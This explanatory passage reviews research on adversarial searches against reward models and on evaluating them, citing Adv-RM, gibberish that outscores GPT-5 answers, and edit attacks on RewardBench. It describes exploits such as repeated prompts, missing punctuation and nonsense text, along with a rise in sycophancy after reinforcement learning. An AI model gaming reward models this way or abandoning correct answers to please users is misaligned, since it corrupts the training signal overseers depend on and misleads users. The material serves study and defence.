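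The Skywork reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Bad outputs that scored high on one reward model rarely scored high on another.

In all these tests, a score counts as "high" if it is above the average for the prompt, a much lower threshold than the top one per cent. An output in the middle of the ranking has essentially no chance of winning best-of-64, while one at the 99th percentile has about a 53% chance. The success rates therefore show that there are errors in roughly the upper half of the ranking, but not that best-of-64 would select them. A team that plans to use best-of-64 could instead set T at the score of a typical winner.

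### Adding the examples to training

Bukharin and colleagues then used the outputs to repair the reward model. They made each output the rejected answer in a pair with an ordinary answer that the target model had scored above average. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer succeeded.

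Language models could train against the repaired reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality declined. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection from overoptimization. Accuracy on *RewardBench* rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a team that looked only at that figure would have missed the improvement. The full procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

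No person checked the added pairs. If the second reward model had underrated a good but unusual answer, the new reward model would have learned to reject it. The search also misses errors that both reward models share.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of that gap. The paper measured sycophancy as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Llama-3.1-8B did this 34.1% of the time before reinforcement learning and 67.6% afterwards. Repairing the reward model with Adv-RM reduced the rate to 47.6%, still well above the starting rate. Beigi and colleagues argue that both reward models had learned the same bias from the same data.

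Beigi and colleagues' own search doesn't need a second reward model. It trains a language model to get high scores while avoiding detection by a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input. Retraining the reward model on the search's outputs reduced sycophancy to 43.1%, while using the classifier to lower the reward for suspicious answers reduced it to 36.4%. They were testing their own method against a rival, so an independent comparison would be useful.

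### A high score that is not worth reaching

Kwa and colleagues supplemented their measurements of how quickly high scores become rare by searching for token strings that Starling 7B-alpha would score as highly as possible, without requiring the strings to make sense. After 1,000 rounds of token changes, the best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama 7B-chat's ordinary texts.

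Would a language model trained on this reward model learn to write that string? Suppose a trained model behaves like Llama 99% of the time and writes the string the other 1%. If Llama's own probability of writing the string is q, and the new probability α is much larger than q, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ α · log(α/q)

The natural logarithm of q was −1,339.7, so

KL ≈ 0.01 × (−4.6 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

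gain in average score ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.0257

With the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a model could instead return only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of its ordinary outputs. If scores were normally distributed, that would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations. Writing the string more often doesn't help, because the KL divergence and the gain in score grow almost in proportion. Any KL penalty above about 0.002 points per nat would outweigh the gain. Best-of-n would need around 10^582 draws for a good chance of including the string.

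The large KL divergence comes from the string's tiny probability. Writing an equally high-scoring output 1% of the time would add only about 0.09 nats if that output had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Kwa and colleagues' search maximized the score and ignored probability, so it would have passed over a likelier output with a slightly lower score. Their result shows that this string is no threat to training, but a search that also rewarded probability might find one that is.

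### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Stronger searches have since found much higher scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to produce meaningless text for two Skywork reward models. One of the models, which ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of tokens an average of −3.4. Gibberish from the two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8.

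Between 93% and 100% of the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, depending on the reward model and the version of the search. Random strings outscored it at most 1% of the time, so these reward models don't overrate nonsense in general. In one run, the success rate rose from 1.1% before training to 100% by the end.

These results show only that bad high-scoring outputs exist. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty, and their search altered the generator's text before scoring it, which ordinary training doesn't do. They also didn't measure how likely a normal language model would be to write the same strings. A simple check for readable language would probably reject these strings.

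The gibberish also had to be long to score highly. In one version of the search, the average score was about 7 when the researchers cut the text at 1,792 tokens, but over 30 at the full 2,048. A search limited to shorter outputs would have missed those scores.

### What the search is allowed to change

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared several kinds of change on the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. They took 100 prompts from *RewardBench 2* on which every reward model in the comparison scored the correct answer above all three wrong ones. They edited the wrong answers until one outscored the correct answer or the search reached 512 steps. The "hardened" reward model had trained on examples of such changes.

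| What the search changes | Success, ordinary model | Average steps | Success, hardened model | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and word order | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Tokens, chosen using the model's internals | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Words, chosen to fit the context | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

The ordinary reward model had perfect accuracy on these prompts before the search began, so a benchmark score gives little idea of how a reward model will respond to text optimized against it. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. Among three newer Skywork reward models, character edits succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 84% against the 8-billion-parameter model.

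In a separate test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a correct answer, which raised the ordinary model's score only 2.3% of the time. Training on one kind of change often gave little protection against another, so a reward model that resists word swaps may still be vulnerable to insertions.

The success rates for edits are valid only if a wrong answer stays wrong. It usually does when the edits turn it into nonsense, but word swaps can change its meaning. In one published example, after 195 swaps, a harmful set of instructions ended with a garbled statement that such content was illegal, so part of the rise in score may have been deserved. A search therefore needs a fresh label for the final text as well as one for the starting text.

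A search over whole responses can stay closer to what a language model would write. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with a language model that tends to write bad answers because it was trained on reversed preferences. At each step, they take its most likely next tokens and choose the one that best combines a high reward-model score with a high probability, so the answers stay fairly fluent. They then use two other language models to check that the answers are bad.

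The same method run in reverse finds good answers with low scores. It clearly beat simpler searches at that task, but did only about as well as they did at finding bad answers with high scores. The second task matters more for best-of-n, because best-of-n can select an overrated bad answer, whereas an underrated good answer is only a missed opportunity.

Errors that a search finds easily may have little effect on training. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against an ordinary and a hardened reward model. In comparisons by a language-model judge, answers from the model trained on the medium-strength hardened version won 46% of the time and lost 40% to 43%. The benefit was modest, which suggests that ordinary training wasn't reaching most of the errors that the edits exposed.

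### When a search finds nothing

If a team labels 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. A search that finds no bad outputs gives no such bound, because the outputs it tries are not a random sample of those the team will use.

The Adv-RM experiment shows that a failed search can be misleading. Style changes never succeeded against the synthetic target, and synonym swaps never met the strict definition. A team that tried only these methods would have concluded that the reward model was robust, but Adv-RM succeeded against the same model on every test prompt.

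A larger search can also reverse the result. Tamber and colleagues tested this on retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. Their smaller search tried up to about 8,000 edited texts per attack, and their larger one tried up to about 131,000.

| Retriever | Success, smaller search | Success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 99.7% |
| Hardened | 9% | 78% |

The smaller search makes the hardened retriever look nearly safe. It is better to report how much effort a search took, as Tamber and colleagues do with their average number of steps, than only whether it succeeded within a fixed limit.

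A search that finds no bad high-scoring outputs is more reassuring if it usually detects flaws that exist. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its reward model has a serious flaw. If the search detects 90% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it detects only 10%, the chance is still 47%. The team can estimate the detection rate by running the search on older reward models with known flaws, though a new flaw may be harder to find.

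This also limits what we can conclude from the failure of Adv-RM's search after two rounds of repair. The repaired reward model was trained on outputs that search had found, so it should resist the same search better than others. A different search, run by people who had no part in the repair, would be a fairer test.

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

Adv-RM's 100% success rate means that the search found a bad output for every test prompt, not that every output, or every high-scored output, is bad. Suppose that for each prompt, one output in a million is bad and outscores all the others. A perfect search would succeed on every prompt, but best-of-64 would return a bad output on only about 0.006% of them, and best-of-10,000 on about 1%. Conversely, selection might return wrong answers on 40% of prompts while a search restricted to character edits succeeds on only 10%.

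Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure rate from targeted tests because they set the probability of choosing each test. They drew starting poses at random from the usual distribution and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A pose with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of being kept, so a fall from it counted ten times as much as a fall from a pose certain to be kept. As with score bands, this weighting gives the right rate on average, even when the predictions are poor, as long as every pose that can lead to a fall has some chance of being kept.

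Adv-RM's outputs come from a search model, a language model trained to write bad answers, so the corresponding weight would be each output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the search model. For outputs like Kwa and colleagues' string, the probability under the original model is so small that the weight is practically zero. The search model may also almost never make some kinds of error that the original model makes, and an estimate based on its outputs would then usually be too low.

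A simpler approach is to use the search to learn which error to look for, then count that error among the outputs selected in practice. For example, a program can easily detect missing punctuation. If it finds two cases among 10,000 best-of-64 winners, that weakness affects about 0.02% of selected outputs, even if the search exploited it on every prompt. The count requires almost no labels, but it covers only the weakness that the search found.
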